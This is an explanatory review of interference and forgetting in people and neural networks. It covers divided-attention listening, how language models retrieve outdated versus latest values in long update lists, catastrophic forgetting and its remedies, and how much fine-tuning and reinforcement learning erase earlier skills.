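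Griffith and colleagues suggest that some human errors are an inevitable result of how similar voices are. Their evidence supports this only in part. The networks did the task well, but people overtook them with a little practice in the loudspeaker experiments, so some of the networks' errors were avoidable. Still, if people and well-trained networks make the same error in the same conditions and at similar rates, that error is weak evidence for a shortage of attention.

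The cue also specifies which voice the network follows, whereas people choose a speaker, change their minds, or follow a spoken instruction such as "listen to the man on the left". People can try harder when a room gets noisier, and they probably refine their idea of a voice as they listen. The network's gains stay the same throughout the mixture, and it cannot strengthen its attention through effort. The model does not cover errors caused by forgetting the goal or letting attention wander.

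### Following two voices

None of these experiments asked anyone to follow both voices at once, so they do not measure divided attention. The network could not easily follow both. In the worked example, gains based on both the low and the high voice would let everything through, leaving the network with the original mixture. It could instead process the same recording twice, once for each voice, and name both words with no loss, whereas a person at a party hears the conversation only once.

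Knight, Rakusen and Mattys (2023), in *Conceptualising acoustic and cognitive contributions to divided-attention listening*, tested people on two voices. In their first experiment, 153 people heard a man and a woman say different sentences at the same time and learned only afterwards whose sentence to type. They got about 44% of the key words right when both voices seemed to come from the same place and 56% when each ear received one voice. Words from the wrong sentence made up only about 4% of responses.

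Knight and colleagues interpret this with a distinction that Norman and Bobrow made in 1975. A task is data-limited if performance depends on the quality of the information, and resource-limited if it depends on how much mental effort a person can devote to it. When two voices cover each other up, parts of the words are missing from the sound, and no amount of effort will recover them.

In a second experiment, with 157 people, the man's voice was filtered into low frequencies and the woman's into higher ones, so neither covered the other. People now got only about 35% of the key words right. Moving the voices apart no longer helped, and giving each ear its own voice made people slightly worse. Scores on a working-memory test also predicted how well people did, though they had not reliably done so with natural voices. This suggests that following two voices draws on a limited resource, even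 if overlap explains many of the errors in following one.

The filtering made the speech sound unnatural, though, which may explain why people did worse and working memory mattered more. Participants also had to remember two sentences until they learned which one to type, so the memory test may have predicted how well they remembered the words rather than how well they divided their attention. Knight and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with people told in advance which voice to follow. That would provide the missing baseline for measuring how much dividing attention lowers performance, and it is the only version of the task that Griffith and colleagues' network could attempt.

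## Do language models confuse old and new information the way people do?

Knight and colleagues' listeners had to keep two sentences in mind until they found out which one to type. Remembered items can also compete when they arrive one at a time and the person has no second task. Psychologists study this with paired associates. A person learns to answer the cue "lamp" with "river", then learns to answer it with "candle" instead. The experimenter later says "lamp" and asks for one of the two words.

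A hospital log has the same structure. Suppose a nurse records a patient's blood pressure three times:

- 120 on arrival
- 128 ten minutes later
- 125 on discharge

Asking for the latest reading, 125, tests proactive interference, because the earlier readings, 120 and 128, may interfere with recalling it. Asking for the first reading, 120, tests retroactive interference, because the later readings may interfere. A language model reads the log in its context, so its errors here involve no change to its weights.

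### What people do with replaced items

In people, new material usually disrupts memory for old material more than old material disrupts memory for new (proactive interference), at least when the test comes soon after learning. Chattaraj and Raj (2026) summarise this research in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* and add that long practice on the old pairs can reverse the balance. They also say that a change of category can strengthen proactive interference, but other research suggests the opposite. *When Does Episodic Memory Contribute to Performance in Tests of Working Memory?* reports that proactive interference builds up over four or five trials with similar material and drops sharply when the material changes, for example from letters to words. The interference comes mostly from the last three or four trials, so it levels off as older trials stop competing.

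People can also remove an item from memory when they no longer need it, such as the wrong phone extension a colleague gave before correcting himself. In one experiment in *Removal of Information from Working Memory* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Oberauer, 2013), 69 people remembered three letters in three frames on a screen, while new letters kept replacing some or all of them. A signal showed which frames were about to change, either 0.2 or 1.5 seconds ahead. People took 1.53 seconds to update one or two letters after the shorter warning and 1.17 seconds after the longer one, apparently because they had used the extra time to remove the old letters. When all three letters changed, the longer warning saved only about 0.05 seconds, which suggests that people can clear a whole set almost at once.

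In *The removal of information from working memory*, Lewis-Peacock, Kessler and Oberauer (2018) propose that permanent removal cuts the link between an item and its position. Without this removal, two items would share one cue and compete whenever the person used that cue.

However, people do not completely discard old information when they update working memory. In *Updating of working memory*, Oberauer and Vockenberg (2009) had people remember letters or patterns in different positions and replaced these items up to 20 times. People updated faster when a replaced item came back in its old position than when it came back in another, so some trace of the old link between item and position remained. Vockenberg (2006), in *Updating of Representations in Working Memory*, describes three similar experiments. In the first, 22 people tracked one letter on the left of a screen and one on the right.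 A letter that had left one side three updates earlier slowed them if it reappeared on the other side, but after four or more updates the effect disappeared. It sometimes lasted longer in the third experiment, in which people had more practice and worked faster.

Lingering links need not cause many wrong answers. People in the first experiment got both final letters right on 90% of trials. In the third, 12 people did so on 97% of trials with two letters, but on only 72% with five. People also rarely report a replaced colour, according to *Working memory is updated by reallocation of resources*. But old items sometimes intrude when the cue is a category. In a task described in *Working Memory Capacity as a Determinant of Proactive Interference and Auditory Distraction*, people study one block of words, then a second block that replaces it. If each block contains a member of the same category,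 people recall the new word less often and the old word more often.

### Forty-six keys with hundreds of updates

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted the log to test language models. Each key was a category, such as "landform", and its values were members of that category, such as "valley". Each list had 46 keys, and each key received between 3 and 400 values in turn, with the updates for different keys shuffled together. The model then had to give the latest value of every key.

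Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling of updates lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. For example, a model that fell from 100% at 3 updates to zero at 400 would lose about 14 points with each doubling, whether from 3 to 6 or from 200 to 400. The largest models still did fairly well at 400 updates, while nearly all the medium-sized ones had fallen to zero.

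Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, offers a simple explanation. If all n values of a key attract equal attention, the model should pick the latest with probability 1/n. But that predicts only 33% accuracy at three updates, where the medium and large models had perfect scores. The softmax formula suggests a better version. Suppose the latest value's matching score is higher than every old value's by an amount s. Its share of the attention is then:

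share = e^s / (e^s + n − 1)

| Values per key | Equal scores (s = 0) | Latest value ahead by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 96% |
| 10 | 10% | 86% |
| 30 | 3% | 65% |
| 100 | 1% | 36% |
| 300 | 0.3% | 15% |

The last column starts near 100% and then falls almost linearly with the logarithm of n. A model's answer depends on more than one attention head, so this is only a sketch, but it shows how a model could favour the latest value and still fail to retrieve it when there are hundreds of old ones.

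More updates also make the list longer, so Wang and Sun ran a control experiment that kept the length constant. Every list had 46 keys with 125 or 350 updates each, and they varied only how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly 100% accurate when it reported two keys, but less than 5% accurate when it reported all 46.

This rules out length as the whole explanation. It also weakens the claim that outdated values are the main problem, because Maverick still performed well with at least 124 of them per key when it had only two answers to give. The control varied the number of answers, not the number of old values. The two seem to combine, with many old values doing the most harm when the model has to retrieve many things at once. People may be similar. *When Load is Low, Working Memory is Shielded From Long-Term Memory's Influence* reports that proactive interference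 in immediate memory tests appears mainly when people have a lot to remember, although results from some experiments conflict with this.

Wang and Sun also made the values longer by joining several words into one string. With ten words, every model's accuracy fell below 40%. They compare this to people's difficulty in remembering longer words. But the models had to reproduce each string exactly, and a model that copied each word correctly 90% of the time would get only about 35% of ten-word strings right. Copying errors could therefore explain much of the drop.

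### Telling a model to forget

People can follow an instruction to forget. *Removing information from working memory with a delay* describes four experiments by Dames and Oberauer in which people saw up to six words and were told after each one whether to remember or forget it. The words they were told to forget became harder to recall, and they remembered the others better.

Wang and Sun tried the same with models by inserting a line such as "forget all the previous updates to visual art" late in the list. Accuracy at 100 updates improved by less than 10 percentage points, and GPT-4.1 mini got worse. The models' errors now clustered on values just before the instruction, possibly because the instruction repeats the name of the key, which could draw attention to that part of the list. Asking models to describe the task first did not help either, although they correctly said the answer was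 at the end.

Inserting a fake conversation into the list worked much better. With 120 updates left, Wang and Sun added a question about the current values, an invented answer from the model, and a new request that introduced the remaining updates. With this break, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. The old values were still in the context, so the change of task must have made the model give them less weight. Accuracy still fell as the number of updates grew.

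### First value or latest value

Chattaraj and Raj tested 39 models on lists with 46 categories and 3 to 300 values in each, asking for both the first and the latest value in a category. With three values per category, accuracy averaged 94% on both questions. Accuracy on the first value was still 96% at 50 values, then fell to 73% at 100, about 46% at 200 and 25% at 300. At 300 values, accuracy on the latest value was 3%.

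To summarise each model, they calculated the area under its accuracy curve, with the number of values N on a logarithmic scale:

score = ∫ accuracy(N) d(log₁₀(N + 1)), from N = 3 to N = 300

A model with perfect accuracy throughout would score about 188. All 39 models scored higher on the first value than on the latest, by an average of 69.5 points. Old information therefore interfered with these models' performance more than new information did, the reverse of the usual human result.

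The design of the lists may account for part of this gap. Each list opens with 46 pairs that give the first value for every category. The latest values are not grouped together in the same way, because the updates are shuffled. A person reading backwards from the end of a long list would have to go through roughly 200 pairs on average before meeting every category. When Wang and Sun put the updates in a fixed order instead of shuffling them, accuracy stayed near perfect up to some number of updates and then collapsed. A fairer comparison would end each list with one final value for every category.

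Chattaraj and Raj also sorted the wrong answers into types:

| Type of error | Asked for the first value | Asked for the latest value |
|---|---|---|
| No value given | 50.8% | 42.5% |
| Another value from the same category | 46.0% | 56.1% |
| Value from another category | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Value not in the list | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Nearly correct value | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Chattaraj and Raj call the two patterns qualitatively different, with passive loss in one case and active intrusion in the other. Their figures show a milder difference, since both kinds of error are common on both questions. Wang and Sun, by contrast, found that models increasingly gave values that were not in the list as the number of updates grew very large. They also found that most errors at low interference were values from just before the latest one, whereas Chattaraj and Raj found that errors came from early in the list.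 The claim that models tend to give the earliest values therefore needs more evidence.

Chattaraj and Raj explain the loss of first values with an idea from research on people, that new memories can overwrite old ones that have not yet stabilised. *The Role of Consolidation in Interference-Based Forgetting* (Quevedo Pütter, 2024) critically re-examines the behavioural evidence for that idea in people. The idea fits these models poorly, because each position in the text can draw only on earlier positions. The keys and values a model computes for the reading of 120 are complete before 128 arrives, and later text cannot change them. A model that gives the wrong first value has therefore failed to select the right one, and the same is true when it gives the wrong latest value.

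### Reasoning models

Writing out its reasoning, which might let a model search the list step by step, helped with the first value but not the latest. The six reasoning models in Chattaraj and Raj's study averaged 178 on the first value, against 150 for the other 33 models. On the latest value, their published scores average about 55, against 91 for the others. OpenAI's o1 was joint best on the first value and 35th out of 39 on the latest.

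Wang and Sun compared four models with and without reasoning, and in three of them reasoning did not help. They could test the reasoning versions only up to about 100 updates because longer lists used up the output space. With 46 answers to find, the amount of reasoning available for each one may matter as much as the interference.

### Does a larger model cope better?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether larger models resist proactive interference better. Both report R², the share of the differences between models that a predictor accounts for. Wang and Sun report an R² of 0.26, and size was the predictor that mattered. Chattaraj and Raj report 0.06 for size, which is not statistically significant, although size accounted for 0.49 of the differences in how well models remembered the first values.

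The 0.26 figure comes from 30 open models, whose sizes are public, and covers size and context length together. Context length had no significant effect. Among models with similar context lengths, the link with size was stronger, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Chattaraj and Raj included many proprietary models and had to estimate their sizes. They give GPT-4.1 nano the same 1.76 trillion weights as GPT-4.1, and GPT-5 nano the same 2.5 trillion as GPT-5, although "nano" models are the small versions. Errors like these would make any real link between size and accuracy look weaker.

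They suggest another reason is that their sample had more mixture-of-experts models. These use only some of their weights for each token, so the total number of weights overstates their working size. Wang and Sun also found that such models did no better than ordinary ones of the same total size, and often did worse.

The two results are also closer than they look. With 39 models, an R² of 0.06 has a 95% interval that reaches about 0.27, so Chattaraj and Raj's data cannot exclude the effect Wang and Sun found. Larger models are probably somewhat better at retrieving the latest value, but size leaves most of the differences between models unexplained.

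### The balanced models

Chattaraj and Raj conclude that transformer attention inherently protects early information at the expense of recent information. They suggest that early tokens gain influence because every later position can attend to them. Claude Opus 4.5 is an awkward case for this explanation, because it did almost as well on the latest value as on the first, and it is not the only one:

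| Model | Score, first value | Score, latest value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 | 164.4 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 | 87.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 | 38.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 162.5 | 124.2 | 38.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 142.6 | 128.5 | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 139.6 | 131.0 | 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 | 8.1 |

The six smallest gaps among the 39 models all belong to Claude models. All 39 are transformers, so architecture alone cannot determine the size of the gap. Training, or design choices that differ between companies, must account for much of it. Architecture could still explain why the gap had the same direction in every model, but the study included no other kind of network and did not examine attention directly. Chattaraj and Raj leave open whether the asymmetry is architectural or learned, although their wording is stronger elsewhere.

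Some of the scores also look unreliable. GPT-5 ties with o1 at 186.4 on the first value, yet its accuracy at 300 values was 38%, while o1's was 100%. If accuracy fell evenly between 200 and 300 values, GPT-5 could have scored at most about 182. The large differences between models are probably real despite such errors, but the small ones may not be.

Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 scored lower on the latest value than GPT-4.1 (99.2 against 118.6), while Claude Opus 4.5 scored well above Claude Opus 4. Neither study includes models as recent as Claude Opus 5, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.

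### Nobody gave people the same lists

Wang and Sun write that people are highly accurate at this task, but they report no human data. Chattaraj and Raj recruited no human participants. Both compare their models with earlier research on people, which used much smaller tasks.

The full task would be impossible for a person. A list with 46 categories and 300 values in each contains 13,800 pairs. Reading one every two seconds would take more than seven and a half hours, and the person would then have to recall 46 final values. In an experiment by Middlebrooks and colleagues, students with full attention recalled only 39% of 20 words, so high accuracy seems unlikely even if each category had only a few values, although the category names would help.

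Wang and Sun cite Oberauer and Vockenberg for the claims that people actively unlink outdated items and that extra updates eventually stop doing harm. But Oberauer and Vockenberg mainly found that old links persist, and Ecker and colleagues provide better evidence for the first claim. Research on successive trials supports the second claim, but that differs from pairing a single cue with hundreds of items.

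Competition from old information reaches further back in models than in people. For people, it comes mainly from the last few trials, and the lingering links in Vockenberg's experiments faded after a few updates. Forgetting limits the number of competitors. A model's context keeps every old value, so the number of competitors grows with the list. The usual human advantage for recent material might also shrink or reverse if a cue had 300 partners instead of two, but no experiment on people has shown whether it would. A feasible test would give people and models the same lists of three to five categories, with up to 20 values each, and ask both questions.

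### Making a model ignore old values

The simplest remedy is to ask about two keys at a time, which should recover most of the answers but would take 23 runs of the model to cover 46 keys. Llama 4 Maverick could report two keys almost perfectly from a list on which it failed when asked for 46.

Xie proposes changing the model itself. His system, SleepGate, adds a small network that gives each stored item a retention score r between 0 and 1, with low scores for items that a later one has replaced. It then adds a penalty to the item's matching score before the softmax:

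penalty = 5 × ln(r)

Before rescaling, this multiplies the item's weight by r⁵. An item with r at 0.5 keeps about 3% of its weight, and one with r at 0.01 keeps a ten-billionth. In the blood-pressure log, the gate should leave the weight on 125 unchanged and reduce the weights on 120 and 128 to almost zero.

Xie trained a transformer with about 793,000 weights on invented tokens and tested it on 200 lists of each length:

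| Values for the key | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with SleepGate | 82.5% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 73.5% | 30.5% | 16.5% |

The same transformer without the gate scored 8% even when the key had only one value and nothing could interfere with it. It had not learned the basic task, so the comparison cannot show how much of SleepGate's advantage comes from reducing interference. At 30 values, 62% of SleepGate's answers were outdated. Xie suggests that small amounts of attention leaking from 29 old values could add up, but at a ten-billionth each they would be negligible. The gate more likely failed to give the old values low scores, which fits his other suggestion that it could not tell so many similar items apart. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in a full-sized language model, where it would also have to keep old values that a user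 might later ask about, such as the patient's blood pressure on arrival.

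## Why does learning a second task erase the first in a network?

When training changes a weight, no copy of the old value remains, and an old skill can disappear within a few rounds of training. By contrast, a language model that gives an outdated blood-pressure reading still has the correct one in its context.

### The sums that disappeared

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen drew attention to the problem in 1989 with a network that learned addition. They trained it on the 17 sums in which one of the numbers is 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it knew them thoroughly, they trained it on the 17 sums in which one of the numbers is 2, and kept testing it on the old ones. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reviews the results:

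| Training on the new sums | Old sums still correct |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Up to 5 trials | 20% |
| 5 more trials | 1% |
| 15 trials | 0% |

Roger Ratcliff reported similar losses in 1990 for networks of several types and sizes. Researchers already knew that new learning disturbs old learning in a network but had often described the effect as mild.

McCloskey and Cohen also tested a network on paired associates, with a second list that gave each cue word a new partner. An extra input showed the network which list to use. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) reports that the network lost virtually all of the first list before it got anything right on the second, whereas people still recalled more than half of the first list after learning the second.

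A network can fail every question about old material and still retain some of what it learned. Hetherington and Seidenberg tested this with a measure called savings, which dates back to the 19th-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. They retrained networks on the old material and timed the relearning, which was often very quick, so some of the old learning had survived. Later work found that networks sometimes lose more of the old learning than these results suggested.

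### Why overlap does the damage

The simplest case is a unit with two inputs and two weights that outputs the weighted sum. Write x_A for the pair of inputs in task A and x_B for the pair in task B. The product x_A · x_B, which measures their overlap, comes from multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Gradient descent on the squared error for task B changes the weights by:

change in weights = 2 × learning rate × (target for B − output for B) × x_B

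The output for task A is the weights multiplied by x_A in the same way, so it changes by:

change in A's output = 2 × learning rate × (target for B − output for B) × (x_A · x_B)

Training on B therefore disturbs A whenever B still has an error and the inputs overlap. In the formula, the size of this disturbance does not depend on how well the unit had learned A.

Let x_A be (1, 1) with a target of 2, and x_B be (1, 0) with a target of 0. Their overlap is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. The unit starts with weights of zero and trains on one task at a time until that task has no error:

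| Training | Weights | Output for A (target 2) | Output for B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Task A | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Task B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Task A again | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Task B again | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 |
| Many more rounds | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 |

Learning B cuts the unit's output on task A from 2 to 1. The weights (0, 2) solve both tasks, so the unit has enough capacity for both. But the second input is 0 in task B, so training on B never changes the second weight. Only training on A raises it, and each round of alternating between the tasks halves the error on A that remains after training on B.

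Now let x_B be (1, −1) with a target of 4. The overlap is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. Training on B moves the weights from (1, 1) to (3, −1), and A's output is still 3 − 1 = 2.

Overlap can also help. If x_B were (1, 0) with a target of 1, the unit would get B right as soon as it had learned A. Removing all overlap to prevent interference would also prevent this transfer.

The last layer of a deeper network works in much the same way, except that its inputs are the activity of the hidden units. French argued in the early 1990s that catastrophic forgetting comes largely from overlap between these hidden representations, the same kind of sharing that stopped Musslick and colleagues' networks from performing two tasks at once. Training on the second task also changes the earlier layers, so the representation of the first task can shift too.

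In 1993, McRae and Hetherington found that a network can learn new examples without catastrophic interference if it has first trained on a random sample from a subject with a lot of regular structure. The new examples resemble those it has already learned, so it has only small errors to correct. Language models first train on an enormous sample of text, which may be one reason they usually forget less dramatically than the addition network.

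### Remedies and their costs

Replay, also called rehearsal, mixes old examples into the new training, which has the same effect as alternating between A and B has for the small unit. The drawback is having to store the old examples. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) point out in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that this store has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

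In 1995 Anthony Robins found a way to replay without the original examples. He fed random inputs to the trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these "pseudopatterns" into the training on new material. Pseudopatterns protect old learning less well than real examples do. Suppose the small unit has learned A, so its weights are (1, 1). A random input of (1, 2) then gives an output of 3. Training on this pseudopattern together with B changes the weights to (0, 1.5), so A's output becomes 1.5, compared with 1 without replay and 2 if A itself were replayed.

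Kirkpatrick and colleagues left the data alone and penalised changes to important weights. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, trains the network on task B by minimising:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

L_B is the error on task B, θ_i is one weight, and θ*_A,i is the value that weight had after the network learned A. F_i, the Fisher information, estimates how much the weight matters to A, and λ sets how strongly to protect A. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to A.

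Elastic weight consolidation was tested on pictures of handwritten digits. Each task scrambled the pixels in its own fixed way, so all the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but left too little freedom to learn the next task. With elastic weight consolidation, the network learned many tasks in a row, and its error rate rose only modestly.

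The method also let one network learn several Atari games in sequence. Each of the ten games counted for at most 1 point, so the maximum total score was 10. Plain training never got above 1, because the network could play only one game at a time. The successful system also replayed recent experience within each game and gave each game a few weights of its own, so its success was not due to the springs alone.

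The formula treats each weight separately, which is a weakness when two weights could compensate for each other. In the small unit, both weights matter equally to A, so F is 1 for both. With λ at 2, the penalty holds the second weight at 1, and the first settles at 0.5. The unit then outputs 1.5 for A instead of 2, and 0.5 for B instead of 0, although weights of (0, 2) would have solved both tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect this to matter less in a large network, because many settings of the weights solve the same task and one that also solves B is likely to lie nearby. Computing F exactly also takes longer the more outputs a network has, according to *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021). That is a serious obstacle for a language model, which has an output for every token in its vocabulary.

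Giving each task its own units avoids the problem, but has the same drawback as when separate units let a network run tasks in parallel. Gating hidden units with a task signal, as in the drone network, has a similar effect within one network. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating* (Flesch, Nagy and colleagues, 2023), a network judged a blob's horizontal position in one task and its vertical position in the other. After training on the tasks one after the other, it applied the second rule to both. When examples of the two tasks were mixed at random, it learned both perfectly, and about a fifth of its hidden units came to respond to only one task.

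Flesch and colleagues then added a learning step that strengthens the connections from each task signal to the hidden units that carry information relevant to that task. This let the network retain the first task while learning the second. The method still requires a signal that identifies the current task, which is often missing when a language model trains on ordinary text.

Another remedy is to make representations or updates sparse, so that each new item changes few weights. French's version slightly raised the activity of the most active hidden units for each pattern and lowered the activity of the rest. It reduced forgetting as long as there were not too many patterns, but networks with sparse representations generalise less well to new examples.

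### A fast memory and a slow one

McClelland and colleagues proposed that the brain avoids having to choose between overlapping and separate representations by using two memory systems. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly and uses overlapping representations, so it can discover what experiences have in common. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores individual events quickly. It then replays them repeatedly, and the neocortex changes a little each time. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) trace some of these ideas back to the neuroscientist David Marr.

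To show why the neocortex would have to learn slowly, McClelland and colleagues trained a network on facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can grow, move and fly. Then they taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. When they presented only the penguin facts repeatedly, the network learned them quickly but began to treat other animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as if they had the same abilities. Its knowledge of birds became much less accurate, while its knowledge of fish improved slightly because fish swim. When they mixed the penguin facts in with the old ones, the network took much longer to learn about penguins but lost almost nothing.

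The hippocampus has to store a new event without disturbing its memories of recent ones. O'Reilly and Norman explain in *Hippocampal and neocortical contributions to memory* that far fewer of its cells fire at any one time than in the neocortex, which reduces the overlap between memories. In terms of the small unit, this keeps x_A · x_B close to zero. The hippocampus can give up generalisation because the neocortex provides it.

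The main evidence comes from brain damage. In 1957 Scoville and Milner described a patient, HM, after surgeons had removed large parts of his hippocampal system. His intellect was intact and he remembered the distant past, but he had great difficulty forming new memories and had lost those from the weeks and months before the operation. In two studies, rats whose hippocampal system was damaged within a day of an experience later behaved as if it had never happened, while those damaged later did much better. This is hard to explain if the brain keeps a short-lived copy and a long-lasting copy from the start, because older memories should then be no stronger than recent ones.

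Researchers had also found that hippocampal cells active together while a rat explored tended to be active together again when it slept. McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that there was little direct evidence that the hippocampus restores patterns in the neocortex, and they treated their account as provisional. French and, independently, Ans and Rousset showed in 1997 that the scheme works in simulation. Each built a pair of networks, one for new learning and one for long-term storage, that exchanged pseudopatterns and forgot gradually.

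### How much fine-tuning erases

Developers fine-tune a language model by continuing its training on a smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured both kinds on models with up to 8 billion weights. They trained each model on one task, then tested it on other tasks, including mathematics and two sets of safety questions. The answers for supervised training came from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss means a slight improvement:

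| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
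| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The losses from supervised training are large, but developers who release models seem to avoid most of them. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 released models with the versions their developers started from. On 12 benchmarks, forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and well below what earlier studies suggest. Larger models generally forgot less.

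They counted forgetting question by question, because an average can hide it. A model that forgets one president and learns another has the same score as before. They also subtracted the share of losses that luck would produce on a test with k options per question:

lucky losses = (1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Suppose accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, and no question changes from wrong to right. The model has lost 10% of the questions, of which 0.2 / 3 × 0.3, or 2%, were probably lucky guesses. That leaves 8%. (Harmon and colleagues give about 6% for this example, which does not match their formula.)

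The training data probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. Chen and colleagues trained on one narrow task at a time, mostly with a high learning rate. A lower rate reduced forgetting but led to worse performance on the new task. Among Harmon and colleagues' models, those trained on a broad mixture of reasoning problems showed little to moderate forgetting, while a family trained only on programming forgot a lot. A broad mixture acts partly like replay, since it keeps exercising many of the old skills.

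### Lost or only harder to reach

Some of the measured forgetting comes from a change in how models reply. Harmon and colleagues read individual answers and found that models specialised in programming often wrapped their answers in computer code, and that some replied with a number when the test asked for the letter of an option. The scoring program would mark such replies wrong even if the model knew the answer.

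Other studies also indicate that much of the knowledge survives. Chen and colleagues cite two in which a little retraining revived lost abilities, much like Hetherington and Seidenberg's savings. In a third, a carefully chosen prompt was enough, so the weights must still have contained the lost abilities.

In other cases, the network really does lose the knowledge. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained models of about 6 million weights on mostly English text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. Estimates of a language model's storage capacity range from 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model of this size holds at most about 3 megabytes. A version trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one trained on 17,000 tokens per weight lost English as it gained Spanish, even with a penalty for forgetting. Some developers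 train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run, so this limit could affect models that people use.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, traced much of the forgetting to the output embeddings, the rows of weights, one per token, that a model uses to calculate how likely each token is to come next. They fine-tuned five models, freezing different parts in turn, and found that the forgetting was concentrated in the rows of tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. A likely reason is that training lowers the score of every token except the one that comes next, so the score of a token that never appears only goes down. Editing those rows after training recovered less than 5% of what the model had forgotten. Preventing the rows from drifting during training worked far better.

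### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models trained with reinforcement learning kept almost all of their old skills. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached the same conclusion in *RL's Razor* by training dozens of models with different settings. Their models, which had 3 billion weights, learned to do mathematics, answer science questions or use tools. Among models with equal accuracy on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning did better on the old ones. A model that controls a simulated robot arm showed the same pattern.

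They explain it by how far training moves a model's outputs. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities for the same outcomes:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P × ln(P / Q)

To test the explanation, they used a small network that had to classify digits as odd or even by naming any digit of the right kind. Suppose that, when shown a 4, it gives "4" a probability of 0.60, "0" a probability of 0.02, the other even digits 0.08 together and the odd digits 0.30. Reinforcement learning rewards any even digit, so the network can drop the odd ones and scale up the rest. The divergence from its new probabilities to its old ones is then ln(1 / 0.7), or 0.36. If a supervised trainer instead uses "0" as the label for every even digit, the network has to move all its probability to "0". It reaches the same accuracy, but the divergence is ln(1 / 0.02), or 3.9.

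The divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. These figures use the divergence in the opposite direction, from old to new, which predicted forgetting slightly better. The size of the weight changes accounted for only 34% to 58% in the small network. Models given supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence forgot even less than models trained with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come from the answers a model trains on rather than from the algorithm.

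One of Chen and colleagues' results does not fit this explanation well. They used supervised learning to train each model on its own correct answers to the training questions. In theory these answers have the smallest possible divergence from the original model, yet the models forgot much more than with reinforcement learning. Collecting fresh answers at the start of each round of training removed most of the forgetting. Chen and colleagues conclude that the answers have to come from the current model, and they found that divergence did not always predict forgetting. Another possibility is that repeated training on a fixed set of answers pushes a model towards those answers and further from its original behaviour than the theory assumes.

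In a simulation, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can also erase more old knowledge than supervised learning. They represented a model's knowledge as a bell curve and trained it to match a new one. With a single curve for everything, the model lost 70% of its overlap with the old knowledge under the reinforcement objective and 64% under the supervised objective. With separate curves for old and new knowledge, which they consider more realistic, it lost 12% under the supervised objective and almost nothing under the reinforcement objective.

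*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the circuits, or groups of attention heads that work together, in a 3-billion-weight model before and after it learned to answer science questions. Here too, reinforcement learning did less damage than supervised training, though supervised training taught the new task faster.

Reinforcement learning can still cause severe forgetting. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes a model that learned by reinforcement while also following written instructions, an ability that no training step reinforced. The model gradually lost this ability, and the score fell to zero in every run that continued long enough. Harmon and colleagues saw similar forgetting after supervised and reinforcement training in the released models, but those models differed in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence against the controlled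 experiments. Those experiments used models with at most 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones.

### What works best now

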